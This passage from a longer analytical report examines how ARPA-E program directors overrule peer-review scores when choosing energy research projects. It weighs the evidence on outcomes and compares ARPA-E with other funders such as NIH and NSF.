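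The National Academies attribute the difference to the agencies' budgets. DARPA's was about ten times as large, and DARPA could count on funding the next year, while ARPA-E might get none. The Academies thought ARPA-E probably could not copy DARPA's system without a larger and more certain budget.

This explanation is only partly convincing. ARPA-E could in principle spread the $175 million it committed in OPEN 2021 over three years, at about $58 million a year, without spending more in total. The harder problem is that an agency with a small budget would have to hold back money for ideas that might not come, and turn down proposals it already had. It would also have to judge each idea without seeing the competing proposals, and judging is already difficult when proposals have little in common.

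By fiscal 2022 ARPA-E's appropriation had risen to $450 million, and the agency kept its three-year cycle for OPEN calls. Its budget is still uncertain, with a 57 percent cut proposed for fiscal 2026. The agency now also has a small call, SPARKS, with a much longer application window. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists SPARKS as accepting applications until September 2029, with $10 million in total, about as much as four average OPEN awards.

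## How program directors choose projects that reviewers scored lower

ARPA-E keeps both the outside reviewers' scores and the program directors' decisions, so researchers can work out which projects a program would have funded if it had followed the scores alone. They cannot do this for DARPA, which doesn't use outside peer review.

Goldstein and Kearney made this comparison with ARPA-E's records from 2009 to 2015. They describe their study as the first to measure quantitatively how individual discretion affects a research funder's choice of projects. Their data cover 1,216 full applications to focused programs, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. Each application had an average of three reviews. They also interviewed nine current and former technical staff.

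### Which projects count as promoted

For a program that funded N projects, Goldstein and Kearney rank all the applications by review score and draw a line below the Nth highest. If the program had strictly followed the scores, it would have funded every proposal above the line and none below it. They call a funded project below the line "promoted" and an unfunded proposal above it "demoted". For every promoted project, the program turned down one that reviewers had scored higher.

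BEEST, an early program on car batteries, received 74 proposals. Goldstein and Kearney's chart shows nine funded proposals (elsewhere they give the number of funded teams as ten). If ARPA-E had chosen by score alone, those nine would have been the highest-scoring proposals. Instead, the funded proposals came from across the range of scores, and many were outside the top nine.

The position of the line depends on how one combines the reviewers' scores. The mean gives each reviewer equal weight. Ranking proposals by their lowest score favors those that nobody dislikes, while ranking them by their highest score favors those with a champion, a reviewer who rates a proposal highly even if others do not. A project can be promoted under one ranking and not under another, as in this invented program that funded two of its four applications:

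| Proposal | Reviewers' scores | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | No |
| B | 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | Yes |
| C | 4.9, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 | Yes |
| D | 3.6, 3.4, 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | No |

A and B have the two highest mean scores and the two highest minimum scores, so C is promoted under both rankings. A and C have the two highest maximum scores, so B is promoted under that ranking.

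Goldstein and Kearney studied 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 and found that 55 percent were promoted when ranked by mean score, 52 percent by lowest score, and 47 percent by highest score. The 28 percent that were promoted under all three rankings would not have been funded under any of them if selection had followed the scores. Another 27 percent were not promoted under any ranking.

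If program directors had ignored the scores, about 69 percent of funded projects would have been promoted, because a proposal picked at random has a 31 percent chance of being in the top 31 percent. No projects would have been promoted if they had followed the ranking exactly. The actual share, 55 percent, is much closer to the result of random choice, but the comparison is rough because the 165 finished projects come from programs with different selection rates.

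This does not mean that program directors disagreed with the experts as often as the figure suggests, because a mean of three scores is not very precise. Scores for the same proposal had an average standard deviation of 0.74, so the mean of three has a typical error of about

0.74 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.43.

The National Academies found that selected applications had a mean score of 3.7 and rejected ones 3.3, a difference about as large as this error. With three different reviewers, many proposals could therefore have scored on the other side of the cutoff. A larger panel might have ranked some of the promoted projects high enough to fund.

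The National Academies put the share of projects chosen against the scores, which they call "discretionarily selected", at 49 percent. They drew the cutoff at the point where a program's money would have run out, rather than at the number of projects it funded. Goldstein and Kearney also tried a budget-based cutoff and found it stricter in nearly every program, which would raise the share of promoted projects. The National Academies' lower figure therefore probably comes from a different set of projects. That figure also comes from Goldstein and Kearney's work as consultants, so it doesn't independently confirm theirs.

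The share of funded projects that were promoted varied from about 30 percent to 91 percent between focused programs. The National Academies suggest that program directors may not all use their discretion to the same degree, but differences in competition could also explain the range. BEEST funded 9 of 74 proposals, so random choice would have given a promoted share of 88 percent. Across ARPA-E's programs, the selection rate for full applications ranged from 10 to 70 percent, so random choice would give promoted shares of 90 to 30 percent, almost exactly the range that the National Academies report. This doesn't show that anyone chose at random. But a program with a high promoted share may have had many applicants, and its director may have paid as much attention to the scores as other directors did.

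### How well the scores predict selection

Program directors do pay some attention to the scores. Goldstein and Kearney estimate how much with a linear probability model:

chance of selection = constant + b × score + program effect + error.

The program effect accounts for some programs funding a larger share of their applicants than others, so b measures how the chance of selection changes with the score within a program. For the mean score, b is 0.194, which means that one more point is associated with a 19 percentage point higher chance of selection. The chance is about 31 percent at the average score of 3.4, so it would be about 50 percent at 4.4.

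If ARPA-E had selected strictly by mean score, the same regression would have given a coefficient of 0.468. The actual relation is about 40 percent as strong. The result for the highest score is similar. The lowest score had a much weaker relation to selection, with each additional point associated with an 8 percentage point higher probability of being selected.

The mean score and the program effects together explain 13 percent of the variation in selection. Much of this probably comes from the program effects, because a model that combines them with the spread of the scores instead of the mean still explains 6 percent, and the spread by itself had no significant relation to selection.

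Applications with higher scores for impact and technical merit were more likely to be selected, but scores for the team's qualifications and management plan had little or no relation to selection. These two criteria made up 40 percent of the overall score in most programs, so a program director can fund a proposal with a low overall score while agreeing with the reviewers about the science.

Suppose reviewers give one proposal 4.5 for impact, 4.2 for merit, and 2.5 for both qualifications and management. They give another 3.4 for impact and merit and 4.5 for the other two. With the usual weights, the overall scores are

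0.3 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.6 and 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.8.

A program director who prefers the first proposal is overruling the scoring weights rather than the reviewers' opinion of the idea. This would tend to help newer teams, whose lack of a long record ARPA-E sees as a disadvantage in ordinary peer review. *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026*, the agency's funding notice for early-career scientists, gives this disadvantage as a reason for the program.

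### Disagreement and champions

Ranking proposals by their mean score ignores how much the reviewers disagree. A proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 2 ranks equal to one with three 3s, even though one reviewer thinks the first is excellent and two think it is poor.

Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E did not treat such proposals equally. When they included both the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in the model, one more point of standard deviation went with a 13.7 percentage point higher chance of selection. The standard deviation of 5, 2 and 2 is

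√((2² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.73,

while that of 3, 3 and 3 is zero. The model therefore gives the divisive proposal an advantage of 0.137 × 1.73, or about 24 percentage points.

They also estimated a model with the highest and lowest scores in place of the mean and standard deviation. One more point on the highest score went with 16.1 more percentage points, and one more point on the lowest with 2.6, which was not distinguishable from zero. In this model the divisive proposal's advantage is

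(5 − 3) × 0.161 + (2 − 3) × 0.026 ≈ 0.30,

or 30 percentage points. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that program directors look for proposals with a champion and are not put off by a reviewer who dislikes them.

However, a third model makes this conclusion less secure. It adds the median, the middle reviewer's score, which is the strongest predictor of the three at 16.4 percentage points per point of score. The coefficient on the highest score drops to 5.6. The proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 2 has a median of 2, so it now has a slight disadvantage of about 2 percentage points. The table compares it with another divisive proposal, which has scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the same mean of 3. The entries are calculated from Goldstein and Kearney's coefficients.

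| Scores included in the model | Advantage of 5, 2, 2 over 3, 3, 3 | Advantage of 5, 3, 1 over 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | +24 points | +27 points |
| Lowest and highest | +30 points | +27 points |
| Lowest, median and highest | −2 points | +18 points |

A champion among the reviewers seems to help a project most when the middle reviewer is at least neutral. If most reviewers are negative, the models differ on whether one champion makes up for it.

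The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation's coefficient runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the 24-point advantage could be as small as 1 point or as large as 46. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the standard deviation's coefficient was no longer statistically significant, while the highest score's coefficient in the model with the median became larger and more significant. The evidence that program directors prefer proposals with a champion is therefore better than the evidence that they prefer disagreement as such.

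This preference makes sense for an agency that expects a few large successes to make up for many failures. A reviewer who gives a 5 may have seen a way for the technology to succeed that the others missed, and averaging the scores loses most of that information. But the data don't establish that the reviewer persuaded the program director. Program directors come from the same technical communities as the reviewers and might have recognized the same strengths without reading the review.

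Goldstein and Kearney also searched the reviewers' comments for 15 words, such as "novel", "risky" and "unrealistic". Only "creative" predicted selection after they controlled for the mean score. A proposal whose reviewers all used the word was 38 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with the same mean score whose reviewers never used it. If one of three reviewers used it, the difference was about 13 points.

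The result for "creative" is interesting but fragile. The word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and testing 15 words makes it more likely that one will seem important by chance. The p-value is about 0.005, which means that a relation this strong would appear about once in 200 tests if no relation existed. A strict correction for 15 tests multiplies the p-value by 15, to about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

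Reviewers' use of the word "risky" did not clearly predict whether a proposal was selected, even though ARPA-E exists to fund risky research. More surprisingly, reviewers who called a proposal risky gave it higher scores on average than those who did not use the word, so they, at least, do not seem to have marked proposals down for risk. Reviews at ARPA-E that used the word "novel" had about the same average score as reviews that didn't. Critics of peer review usually say it penalizes novelty as well as risk, though, and there is evidence from other funders that reviewers do penalize novel proposals.

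### The reasons program directors give

Several program directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. A score of 2 might reflect a fatal error in the chemistry or a doubt about whether the budget is large enough, and the program director has to read the comment to find out which. The applicant's reply may also show that a low score came from a misunderstanding. Goldstein and Kearney's data include the scores but not the replies, so a project funded for this reason still counts as promoted.

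Program directors also considered who wrote each review. They might discount the opinion of someone whose expertise was far from the subject, or who tended to give everyone low scores. If a proposal would get three 4s from typical reviewers, replacing one of them with someone who always scores 1.5 points lower reduces its mean from 4.0 to 3.5, which could easily put it below the line. Goldstein and Kearney could not test how often program directors made such corrections, because the median reviewer in their data wrote only six reviews, and 79 percent of reviewers worked on a single program.

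Program directors also choose lower-scored projects to get a mix of technical approaches, as in SWITCHES. BEEST likewise funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. Outside reviewers each see only a few proposals, so they can't judge what one would add to the whole program.

Suppose a program can fund two projects. The two highest-scoring proposals each have a 20 percent chance of success, but both depend on the same new anode material, so they will succeed or fail together. A lower-scoring proposal uses a different chemistry and has an independent 15 percent chance. (These chances are invented.) Funding the top two gives the program a 20 percent chance of at least one success. Funding one of them together with the lower-scoring proposal gives

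1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.32.

The program director should promote the weaker proposal even if the reviewers judged all three perfectly. Goldstein and Kearney had no measure of how similar the proposals in a program were, so they cannot say how many projects were promoted because they differed from the others.

Some program directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others preferred risky ones throughout. Most directors ran only one program, so nobody can separate their personal preferences from the needs of the subject. Discretion lets an expert pick out an overlooked idea, but it also lets a program director favor a familiar method or a former colleague's line of work. These intellectual preferences are harder to declare than a formal conflict of interest.

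Program directors' backgrounds have changed since 2015. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes a second National Academies review, which found that program directors still use their own expertise and discretion to choose projects. It also found that hiring had shifted toward late-career people and people from national laboratories, and away from people who had worked only in industry. A large majority of current program directors have never worked at a start-up. The selection patterns from 2009 to 2015 may therefore no longer hold.

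### Whether promoted projects did worse

If reviewers' scores are a good guide to results, promoted projects should do worse than funded projects with high scores. Goldstein and Kearney looked for this difference in the 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million in total. They recorded whether each project led to a publication, a patent application or what they call market engagement, such as private investment, a new company or a commercial product. They compared promoted projects with others in the same program, controlling for the type of organization and the size of the initial award.

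They report that promoted projects performed "equally well on average" on these short-term measures. For projects promoted by mean score, none of the differences was statistically significant. But this is a weaker result than it sounds, because a test can fail to find a difference simply by being too imprecise. For patent applications, the estimated difference was +0.026, or 2.6 percentage points in favor of promoted projects, with a standard error of 0.116. The 95 percent interval is

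0.026 ± 1.96 × 0.116, or about −0.20 to +0.25.

The data are therefore consistent with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. Either difference would be very large, since only 42 percent of all the projects led to one. The other measures are also imprecise. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

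| Result | Share of all 165 projects | Estimated difference for promoted projects | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |
| At least one of these | 75% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −2 points | −17 to +13 |

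Promoted projects probably did not do far worse than the others. If they had been 30 percentage points less likely to produce any result, the data would almost certainly have shown it. But a loss of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to a funder, is consistent with the intervals for all five measures.

Goldstein and Kearney ran the same five tests for projects promoted by lowest score and by highest score, bringing the total to 15. Two of the tests gave negative findings. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application (significant at the 5 percent level) and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results (significant only at the 10 percent level). With 15 tests, one or two would be expected to reach the 10 percent level by chance. The two findings also overlap, because a patent application counts toward both.

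Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation, but a very negative review may sometimes identify a real flaw that a champion has overlooked. Program directors seem to pay least attention to a project's lowest score, and promoted projects did detectably worse only when the ranking used that score. Projects promoted under all three rankings also did an estimated 22 points worse on patent applications than projects promoted under only one or two, but the interval runs from −50 to +6 points, which is too imprecise to confirm or rule out this concern.

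A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the demoted proposals. A program director who uses discretion replaces a high-scoring proposal they dislike with a low-scoring one they like. Testing whether this improves a program requires comparing promoted projects with the proposals they replaced, but Goldstein and Kearney could compare them only with the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E funded.

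Suppose 42 percent of promoted projects and 42 percent of funded high-scoring projects lead to a patent application. The program directors' choices made the program worse if 60 percent of the demoted proposals would have led to one with the same funding, and much better if only 25 percent would have. The published comparison would look the same in both cases.

Reviewers' scores can be informative even if they are only weakly related to results among funded projects. A program director doesn't need a special reason to fund a proposal with a mean score of 4.5, but does need one to fund a proposal with a score of 2.5, such as a convincing reply to the reviewers or a method that no other team is trying. The low-scoring proposals that get funded are therefore unusually strong in ways that the scores miss. Similarly, height may predict little about performance among professional basketball players,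 because a short player has to be exceptionally skilled to make the team. If scores lose their predictive power only among funded projects, this would suggest that program directors add useful information, but it would not justify ignoring the reviewers.

The results were also measured early. The latest project in the data started in June 2014, and Goldstein and Kearney stopped counting publications and patent applications at the end of 2015. A new battery can take decades to affect the energy system. Patents are a doubtful measure even in the long run. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that Norman Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed the agency, discounts them. He would rather know how much carbon ARPA-E has kept out of the atmosphere, but thinks this is probably impossible to work out.

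Early averages are an especially poor way to judge a strategy that aims at rare successes. The National Academies point out that projects chosen against the scores might include both more big successes and more complete failures, with the same average. A yes-or-no measure would miss this, because it counts a project that files one minor patent application the same as one that changes an industry. Goldstein and Kearney also compared the numbers of publications, highly cited papers and granted patents, and the amount of private funding, and again found no clear difference. But 165 projects would probably include too few very large successes to compare.

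The National Academies interpret the evidence inconsistently. In one passage they write that too few projects had been completed to run a regression on results, and that there was no evidence so far of poorer outcomes. In their findings they claim "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's choices have the potential to do at least as well as those made with less discretion. Their data support only the first statement. They also mention a hiring study as evidence that discretion can do harm. Employees whom managers had hired despite low scores on a job test tended to leave sooner than those with higher scores.

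Goldstein and Kearney disclose some ties to the subject. Kearney is an investor with The Engine Ventures, which supports some companies with ARPA-E funding. An earlier version of the paper was part of his work at MIT, where his adviser was Pierre Azoulay, a member of the National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E in 2017. The National Bureau of Economic Research released the paper in its working paper series, which is not peer reviewed. None of this is a reason to doubt the calculations, and Goldstein and Kearney are open about most of the limits described here. But outsiders cannot easily check the results because the records are confidential.

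More data now exist, since ARPA-E's total of over 1,700 projects is about ten times the number that Goldstein and Kearney could study. A simple comparison with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in patent applications would need roughly

2 × 0.42 × 0.58 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 380

projects in each group. The agency may well have enough by now, even without the OPEN rounds.

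The second National Academies review included rejected applicants. Lowry reports that companies that won an award went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding than companies that were turned down. This suggests that an ARPA-E award is valuable, that the agency picks good companies, or both. It doesn't show whether program directors choose better than a ranking by score would, because the winners also had ARPA-E's money.

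A cleaner test would have each program fund one demoted proposal, chosen at random, and compare its results with those of the promoted projects. Across the 33 programs in Goldstein and Kearney's data, this would have cost about $79 million at the average award of $2.4 million. Even then, 33 projects would be far too few to detect a 10-point difference.

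## What other research funders show about staff discretion

ARPA-E's records cannot show whether its program directors choose better projects than they would by following the review scores, because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. Other funders handle far more applications, and a few have let researchers experiment on the review process. Their evidence helps answer the more general question of when one informed person should overrule a panel's score.

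That person does not have to be a better judge than the panel. Suppose a panel's mean score typically misses a proposal's true quality by 0.43 points, the error estimated earlier for three reviewers at ARPA-E, and a program director's own rating misses by 0.6. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each rating by the inverse of its squared error. The program director's weight is then

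(1 ÷ 0.6²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.6² + 1 ÷ 0.43²) ≈ 0.34.

If the panel rates two proposals 3.3 and 3.6 and the program director rates them 4.5 and 3.4, the combined ratings are about 3.7 and 3.5, so the agency should fund the first proposal even though the panel ranked it lower. Combining the ratings only works if the program director knows something the reviewers don't, since otherwise both will tend to make the same mistakes. It also fails if the program director's rating reflects a liking for the applicant.

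### What an average score leaves out

Averaging reviewers' scores cannot remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias by redesigning a grant competition on hormone-related diseases at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom had published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

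Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by having a librarian assign each proposal keywords from a standard medical index. They counted a proposal as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper. They estimate that going from the least novel proposal to the most novel lowers the score by 2.7 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher.

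This result does not benefit from the experiment's randomization. Random assignment ensured that different kinds of reviewers saw comparable proposals, but the applicants determined how novel their proposals were. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had to control for the proposals' subjects, their format and the applicants' publication records, which they could do only for submissions from within the university, at most 72 proposals. They also concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

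The randomization does support their other main finding, that reviewers are harsher on proposals close to their own work. In the version with the strictest controls, the closest reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. The finding complicates the way some ARPA-E program directors said they discount reviewers whose expertise is far from the subject. Those reviewers were the more generous ones in this experiment, so ignoring them would have lowered the scores.

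A program director is also an expert and may misjudge unfamiliar ideas for the same reasons reviewers do. Reviewers' bias against novelty is a reason to distrust their scores, but not to trust the program director instead unless the director has learned more about the field, for instance by spending a year designing the program.

Averaging reviewers' scores also hides their disagreements. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of life sciences research, funds projects mostly in order of their average reviewer scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) cites an estimate that the NIH departs from this order about 5 percent of the time. Carson and colleagues asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to imagine making the funding decisions. In each of four rounds, a participant ranked four real but anonymous projects after seeing 30 invented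 reviewer scores for each. Carson and colleagues assigned the scores at random, which let them separate how much participants valued disagreement among reviewers from what they thought of the projects.

The participants were willing to accept an average score 0.1 points worse in return for one more unit of variance. Take a nine-point scale on which 9 is best. (NIH's own scale runs the other way, and Carson and colleagues reversed it for their analysis.) If half the reviewers give a project 8 and half give it 4, its average is 6 and its variance is 4. By this estimate, the project is as attractive as one that scores an average of

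6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4

with no disagreement at all. Participants who worked in the same field as the projects had a stronger taste for disagreement, although Boudreau and colleagues had found that such experts give harsher scores. The two findings are compatible, because someone can be a severe reviewer and still want to fund a project that divides other reviewers.

The effect on funding would be fairly small. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of review scores, an average of 5 percent of funding decisions changed, or 10 percent when they used only field experts' preferences. ARPA-E goes against the ranking for about half of the projects it funds, so a preference for divisive proposals is probably only a small part of why its program directors depart from the ranking.

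The experiment also records what scientists would like to fund, which may differ from what succeeds. Researchers cannot check whether NIH projects on which reviewers disagreed more led to more discoveries, because NIH has not given them access to individual reviewers' scores.

In a second experiment, participants chose a set of projects and then learned that their budget had changed. Those who had to make cuts tended to drop the divisive projects, but those who received more money did not particularly favor them when adding projects. This is a concern for ARPA-E because its budget is regularly under threat.

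One argument for discretion is that a program needs a mix of approaches, which scoring each proposal separately cannot ensure. In the medical school experiment, for example, each reviewer saw only a tenth of the proposals, so none could judge the full set. Of the arguments for discretion, this one depends least on the program director having better judgment than the reviewers.

### Evidence for following the scores

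Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied about 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better peer-review scores tended to have better results. A 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, summarizes their estimates. A score one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant's was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents.

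Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in this data that had scored in the top 20 percent and found that, within this group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. The 2025 review gives the result as an "area under the curve" of 0.54, which means that if one productive and one unproductive grant are picked at random, the productive one has the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

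The two results are consistent if reviewers can recognize very good and fairly weak proposals but cannot rank the ones in between. According to the 2025 review, scores identify the top 2 percent of proposals but have almost no predictive value between 2 and 20 percent. NIH's cutoff usually falls between 10 and 20 percent, so the scores are least useful for the hardest decisions. Fang and colleagues' finding suggests that NIH would lose little by overruling scores in this range, but it doesn't show that staff would choose better.

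Both analyses cover only funded grants, so the low-scoring ones are probably not typical of low-scoring applications, as is also the case at ARPA-E. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* followed 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4 percent. Among the projects NIH eventually funded, those with worse scores differed more from the applications that reviewers had assessed.

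NIH's Kirschstein awards, which support researchers in training, allow a more direct comparison of reviewers' scores with staff discretion. Reviewers recommend applicants, but program staff and institute leaders have some discretion over who receives an award. The reviewers' recommendations predicted who would go on to an independent research career more accurately than the staff's choices did, which counts against the view that staff usually have better judgment. This finding may not apply to ARPA-E, which selects technologies rather than people early in their careers.

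The design of the hiring study that the National Academies cite would be useful for research funding. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers had overruled it because they noticed something it missed, those who did so most should have hired better workers.

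Comparing managers this way doesn't require knowing how each rejected applicant would have performed, but it would be hard to do at ARPA-E, where most program directors run only one program and the programs differ in subject. Applicants for service jobs are also easier to assess with a test than proposals for new kinds of battery. A firm fills the same job many times and soon learns who stays, so it can find out which answers predict success, while nobody has comparable data on new batteries.

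### Favoritism and how to detect it

In *Negotiating science funding*, Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues (2025) describe how discretion can go wrong. They analyzed 4,488 applications to a 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan, where anonymous experts scored the proposals and panels of local science managers made the final decisions. The experts' scores explained only a small part of who won. The most important factor was how close an applicant's organization was to the decision-makers.

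Reviewers' scores explain little of the variation in selection at ARPA-E too. A weak relation between scores and decisions can therefore come from expert judgment or from favoritism, and an auditor who knows only how often staff overrule reviewers cannot tell which. The auditor would also need to know what else predicts selection, such as whether a program director used to work with the applicant. Requiring program directors to record their reasons before a decision would help, although a director who wants to fund a friend can usually find a technical reason to do so.

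Discretion can also favor one group without anyone intending it. Institute directors at NIH can make "exception pay" awards to applications whose scores weren't good enough for automatic funding. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that, in one sample, directors funded about 119 applications with scores between the 35th and 59th percentiles from white researchers, and none from Black researchers.

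The contrast is striking, but the zero alone is weak evidence of bias in these decisions because Black researchers submit only about 1.5 percent of applications. If each of 119 awards had a 1.5 percent chance of going to a Black applicant, the probability that none would do so is

0.985¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. This assumes that Black researchers make up the same share of applicants in that range of scores as they do overall. If their share is larger, a result of zero would be harder to explain by chance. The article proposes using the same discretion to reduce the disparity, which would take relatively few awards because the number of applicants is so small.

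A lottery would prevent favoritism more reliably. *Research Funding*, a 2016 essay, argues for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. This suits the range where NIH's scores predict little. But a random draw might select five versions of one idea, and it cannot take account of an applicant's convincing reply to a mistaken review.

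A funder could also use a lottery to test discretion. It could let a program director choose half the projects from a pool of acceptable proposals, draw the other half at random from the rest, and compare the results. If the program director's choices did no better than the random ones, the funder would have little reason to pay for that judgment. Such experiments are possible, at least at private foundations. In 2023 Carson and colleagues noted that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were testing different funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

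Most of the NIH evidence comes from a system that may not last. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi draws on 22 years as an NIH program officer to describe a fundamental restructuring of the agency's review process, which extends to the principle that scientists decide which research to fund.

### Why NSF staff rarely skipped outside review

From 1990 to 2006, program staff at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) could award small, short grants without outside review, which ARPA-E's program directors cannot do. NSF let them spend up to 5 percent of its budget on these awards, called Small Grants for Exploratory Research. They spent about 0.6 percent, according to the Good Science Project, which argues for changes in how agencies fund research.

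An evaluation based on citations, expert interviews and a survey found that the grant program had supported transformative research. Eight times as many grants might not have done equally well, because staff presumably funded the ideas they found most convincing.

In 2009 the NSF replaced the program with two others, RAPID for urgent research and EAGER for untested ideas. Staff were still reluctant to use their discretion. *Science* reported in 2014 that the NSF was spending a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should on EAGER, and that many program officers were uncomfortable making awards without outside reviewers.

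The Good Science Project blames the status of peer review, which hardly anyone at a science agency wants to be seen opposing. A colleague can discourage a program officer from skipping it just by asking whether the officer is sure. If an officer skips review and the project fails, the officer has to defend the choice alone, without reviewers' scores to point to. Staff time may also be a factor, since small grants probably take more of it per dollar than large ones.

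Events in 2020 suggest that staff will use such a power when others expect them to. The number of RAPID awards rose sharply that year, when Congress wanted research on Covid. EAGER awards did not rise, and in 2021 they fell to their lowest number since 2010. The pandemic also created an obvious need for quick research, so expectations were not the only change.

ARPA-E makes it easier for program directors to use their discretion. Choosing projects is a large part of their job, and colleagues challenge them for being too cautious as well as for being wrong. They also get written reviews of every full application, and overruling a review they can answer is probably less daunting than deciding without one.

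### Attempts to copy the ARPA model

Several federal offices have tried to adopt parts of the ARPA model, and the National Academies asked three of them, all in the Department of Energy, about their experience. The Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which had a budget of $1.5 to $2 billion a year, adopted the most. It introduced concept papers and expert workshops, let its program managers recommend awards, and began using cooperative agreements that it could end if a team missed a go/no-go milestone.

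Former ARPA-E staff brought many of these practices to the office. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, took charge of the office in 2012, and Mark Johnson, another former program director, ran its work on advanced manufacturing. Danielson told the National Academies that he had chosen not to copy ARPA-E exactly. He hired some key people for limited terms, but the office remained subject to the civil service rules from which ARPA-E is exempt. The office also supports technologies for much longer than ARPA-E does, through large demonstrations and deployment, which is a good reason to keep some staff for more than three years.

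The National Academies regard this as evidence that ARPA-E has improved the Department of Energy. They show that the office adopted the practices, but do not report whether its projects produced better results afterward.

The department's electricity office adopted fewer of ARPA-E's ideas. It opened its competitions to applicants outside its existing circle and began funding several projects on a topic instead of only the highest-ranked ones. It also admired how ARPA-E's program directors attack each other's proposals, but found this hard to imitate. Its own program managers had typically been there for a very long time and had "developed constituents", outside groups with an interest in their programs, which made frank debate difficult. A program director who will leave in three years has less to lose by telling a colleague that a program is a bad idea.

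The Department of Energy's fossil energy office answered "no" when the National Academies asked whether any of ARPA-E's practices could or should be transferred to the rest of the department. It gave no reason, and described its coordination with ARPA-E as "poor and partial". However, after reviewing the data from an ARPA-E program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, the office funded three of the program's 15 projects itself.

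The Department of Homeland Security's version of ARPA was never able to use its broad legal mandate. According to the National Academies, William Bonvillian told Congress in 2007 that officials elsewhere in the department's science directorate had controlled the agency's funding and effectively made all its investment and award decisions. This case therefore does not show whether staff discretion works in homeland security research.

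Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the parts of the ARPA model depend on each other, so an agency that adopts only some of them may gain little. They list an independent and flexible organization, programs that staff design themselves, discretion over selection, and active management of projects. A simple example shows how two of these could reinforce each other. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year for three years, and a program director can tell after the first year whether it will fail. Stopping a failing project then saves $2 million. If 20 percent of an agency's projects fail, the power to stop them saves an average of

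0.2 × $2 million = $0.4 million per project.

If the agency uses its discretion to choose riskier projects and 80 percent of them fail, the same power to stop projects saves $1.6 million per project. That power is therefore worth more when the agency chooses riskier projects, and it also lowers the cost of choosing them.

Azoulay and colleagues present this as a proposal that nobody has tested for research agencies. The cases support a weaker version. The NSF's experience suggests that allowing staff to use discretion achieves little unless managers also expect them to use it, and the homeland security office shows that a legal mandate has little effect if officials elsewhere make the decisions. The electricity office's trouble with frank debate suggests that short terms matter too. All of these conditions concern whether staff are really free to choose, and an agency cannot create them just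 by copying procedures such as workshops and concept papers.

Active management may be easier to separate from the rest of the ARPA model. DARPA, on which ARPA-E was modeled, has varied widely in how closely it manages projects. In the 1960s and 1990s it issued broad announcements and relied on picking the right people. Under directors George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s, it put more emphasis on milestones and go/no-go reviews. DARPA's early computer network, which led to the internet, dates from the 1960s. Its program manager, Robert Taylor, chose a team he had assembled over Raytheon, a large defense contractor, partly because he thought the team was a better cultural fit.

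## How milestones are renegotiated and teams redirected

ARPA-E's milestones start as guesses about experiments nobody has done, so the agency reopens a team's work plan as results come in, at least once a quarter. The National Academies write that a project's direction, funding and continuation are all "at stake each quarter".

### What happens in a quarter

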